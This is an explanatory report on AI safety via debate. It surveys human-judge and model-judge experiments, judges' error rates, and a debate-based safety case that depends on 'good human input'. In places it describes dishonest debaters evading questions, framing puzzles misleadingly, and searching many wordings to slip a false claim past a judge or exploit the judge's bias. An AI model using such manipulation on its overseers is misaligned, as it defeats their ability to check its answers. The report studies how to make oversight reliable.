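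Ought analysed 49 arguments and 2,722 judgements. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. The method classified 65% of claims correctly when judges also saw quotations for and against the claim, and 69% when they saw subclaims as well. But Ought chose the cut-offs for accepting a step after seeing the results. With two other sets of cut-offs, the accuracy for arguments with subclaims was 59% and 55%.

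The judges' errors were partly random and partly shared. Different people gave very different estimates for the same step, but they also tended to believe the claims. For most steps the average estimate was above 50%, even when the expert had designed the claim to be false.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) divides such errors into two kinds. It models the person as a verifier who may make mistakes, and its guarantee depends on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Each application has to supply both rates. Ought's examples include both kinds of error.

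- One false claim said that a film was about high-school activists. The quotations called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, but a careful judge could easily accept the claim from these words alone, so the check itself was weak.
- Another said that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims showed that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread. None of them showed that the politics was the reason, and the judges overlooked the gap.

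At one cut-off, nine false claims passed, and in eight of those cases the judges had failed to notice that key evidence was missing. The second expert couldn't point this out, because rebuttals had to be quotations and a quotation can't show that something is absent. Ought suggested letting the expert explain the objection in their own words, which might remove many of these errors with the same judges.

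### Judging a whole debate

The PSPACE theorem requires a judge who never gets the final check wrong. In their trials with physics puzzles, Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. They first planned to show transcripts to many paid online workers, then switched to able, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate. The debates still didn't work reliably. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or divided the puzzle in a misleading way and then made only true claims about the parts. The team changed the rules whenever it found such a problem, so it reported no accuracy rate for any fixed set of rules.

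Narrowing a debate to one small claim didn't always make the judge's task easy. Barnes and Christiano published part of an honest argument in which the debaters' probabilities for the final claims differed by at most about four percentage points (100% versus 96%). The people in Ought's experiment disagreed with one another by much more than that about single steps.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) measured judges' accuracy under fixed rules. Professional writers argued for the right and wrong answers to questions about short stories, and other writers added counter-arguments. The judges were the better-performing half of 32 people from a pilot. They had up to five minutes for each judgement and could search the story.

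In one story, an alien ship has captured some people and wants to keep them unharmed. The writer defending the wrong answer said the ship's "masters" were bounty hunters, because bounty hunters usually want their captives in good condition. The counter-argument was that the story never mentions bounty hunters. Overall, judges who read the arguments were right slightly less often than judges who didn't, but the difference was not statistically significant.

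*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) used the same collection of stories, but judges saw only what the debaters wrote and the passages they quoted, which the software verified. It compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. Julian Michael says in *Empirical Progress on Debate* (2024) that the team hired half of New York University's debating team as debaters. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) replaced the human debaters with language models and kept human judges for part of the experiment.

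*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded what each judge believed before the debate, so that a judge who already knew the answer would not count as a success.

| Study | What the judges had without a debate | Right without a debate | Right with a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues | five minutes with the story and selected quotations | 74.8% | 72.2% |
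| Michael and colleagues | one adviser, who was wrong half the time | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | only the question and possible answers | 60% | 88% |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* | their own prior belief | 41.3% | 57.6% |

The row for Parrish and colleagues covers judges who had read the counter-arguments and whose pay encouraged them to abstain only if they were less than 60% sure. With a threshold of 75%, judges who had read the arguments gave fewer wrong answers (13.3% instead of 20.7%) but abstained three times as often. About one in six of the answers they gave was still wrong.

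The different baselines probably explain much of the disagreement between the studies. Judges who can search a story for five minutes have less to learn from a debate than judges who can't read it at all. Consultancy is also a weak baseline. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that forcing an adviser to defend an answer it would not endorse can make consultancy look artificially bad.

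The 2026 gain is a rise from 38 to 53 correct judgements out of 92, and a gain this large would be unlikely if debate made no difference (p = 0.028). The paper also claims that the benefit carries over to related subtopics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that rise is no evidence of an effect (p = 1.0). The same is true of the small fall in accuracy after consultancy, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

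We can't tell from these averages whether the judges erred independently, in which case a majority vote would correct most of the errors, or whether everybody got the same questions wrong. To find out, researchers would have to put each question to many judges and report the results for each one.

### Language models in the judge's place

Many experiments on debate use a weak language model as the judge because it is cheaper than a person, but their results don't always match those from human judges. The title of the 2026 study says that weaker AI models, unlike people, do not correct their judgements through debate. Michael reports that when researchers at Google DeepMind used weaker models as judges on tasks with no text to quote from, debate did not help.

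Models can also be bad judges in ways that people are not. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), Khan and colleagues found that stronger consultants persuaded judges more often and made them less accurate. Michael attributes this to the AI judge being far too easy to exploit, since it agreed with the consultant about 90% of the time. In later work, he and his colleagues trained a better-calibrated model to judge, and its accuracy still rose as the debaters became more skilled.

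*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compares people and models as judges of disputed factual claims. After a debate, human judges were right 70.1% of the time and OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time. Models given human-like personas reached 78.5%. Every type of judge did better with debate than with consultancy.

A model that scores higher than people is a poor copy of them. If the people and the persona models judged the same claims, they must have disagreed on at least 8% of them. Equal scores don't show that a model is a good copy either, because GPT-4o and the human judges may have been wrong about different claims. An experiment that uses a model as the judge can show whether a debate protocol works for that model, but evidence about the human oracle has to come from people.

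### Answers that change with the wording

Two wordings of the same question count as two queries to an oracle. A clerk who passes a bill under one description and refuses it under another can therefore still be a consistent oracle, although one of the two answers is wrong.

This becomes dangerous when a debater chooses the wording. Suppose one in a hundred descriptions of a particular improper bill would lead the clerk to pass it. If Alice can try 500 descriptions on a model of the clerk, and the errors are independent, she has a 99% chance of finding one that works. The clerk's error rate for ordinary descriptions would then be almost useless for predicting the error rate in debates.

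Experiments have shown that conversations with language models can shift people's political opinions, so it is unsafe to assume that a person's answer depends only on what the question is about. These experiments don't measure how often an AI system could win a debate with a false claim, because a changed opinion is not necessarily wrong and a debate judge also hears from an opponent.

Michael replies that the other debater can point out manipulation, and that judges can reject arguments from a debater who breaks agreed rules of good faith. This works only if the judge listens. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) suggests that debate may amplify a judge's existing strengths or weaknesses. A judge who is biased but willing to change their mind could end up less biased, because an honest debater can expose the bias. A judge with strong confirmation bias (a tendency to accept whatever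 supports an existing belief) might ignore the correction, and a debater's best strategy would then be to exploit the bias. Debate would therefore work only for judges above some threshold of ability. The paper calls this threshold an intuition, and none of the experiments above tested for one by comparing judges of different ability under the same rules.

### The "good human input" premise

In 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a sketch of a safety case based on debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. This one covers an AI agent that an AI company uses for its own research. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection, perhaps for 12 hours at a time, and sends back something like a research paper. Its developers train it through debates so that it learns to give correct answers.

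One premise of the argument is "good human input", which means that human judgements reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that people, or a model of them, have to judge. The sketch divides this premise into two claims:

- People's systematic error, compared with the truth, stays within some limit.
- The systematic error of the model that simulates those people, compared with their actual judgements, also stays within some limit.

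Random errors matter less, because they should cancel out during training. The sketch also covers only questions about AI research that don't involve value judgements, where it predicts people will have fewer systematic biases. It still describes good human input as likely to be one of the hardest parts of the argument to establish.

They propose to test the first claim with trial debates. Researchers can compare the judges' verdicts with the truth in mathematics and other fields where answers can be checked, but judges may do worse elsewhere. In those other fields, researchers can look for known biases but may miss undiscovered ones. The sketch also doesn't specify how low the error has to be.

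The stability condition from prover-estimator debate gives a rough idea of how accurate people must be. With ρ = 4 and three levels of subclaims, errors at the bottom can grow by a factor of up to 4³ = 64. To guarantee that the final answer is wrong at most 10% of the time, people must be wrong on at most about 0.16% of the bottom questions. Even if people made no mistakes in a trial, researchers would need about 1,900 questions to be 95% sure that people meet this limit. The questions would have to be a random sample of those that trained debaters ask, and several people would have to answer each one so that researchers could separate systematic errors from random ones.

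The theorems describe what happens as problems grow, but none of these experiments measures how human error grows with problem size, and a larger trial of the same kind wouldn't either. Ought's experiment comes closest, since it compared arguments with no support, one layer of support and two layers. But all three versions concerned the same claims about the same short reviews, so the deeper arguments added help without making the problem larger. Ought hoped to extend the method to arguments with five layers and to claims about whole collections of books. UK AISI notes that most debate experiments have used one collection of short stories and simple protocols with few levels.

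The research group EleutherAI tested how accurately the language model GPT-3 could work out nested arithmetic expressions one step at a time. It got 66% right with one level of nesting, 39% with two and 17% with three. A similar experiment with people could keep the same judges and type of question, and double the length of the text or the number of steps each round. If the error rate stayed level, that would support applying the theorems to larger problems. If it rose as quickly as GPT-3's, people would soon fail to meet the guarantee.

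Most of the experiments also use questions whose answers somebody already knows, because otherwise nobody could score the judges. Michael describes the usual method, called sandwiching, in which researchers test whether a non-expert with AI help can match an expert. The hope is that an expert with the same help could reliably judge work that no person can check. But debaters helping an expert might argue about things that the expert doesn't understand, whereas the debaters in these experiments argue about things that an expert does. An expert may also be harder to mislead than a non-expert, or may be just as easy to mislead and more confident. Sandwiching experiments can't show which, because they score the judges only on questions that experts can already answer.
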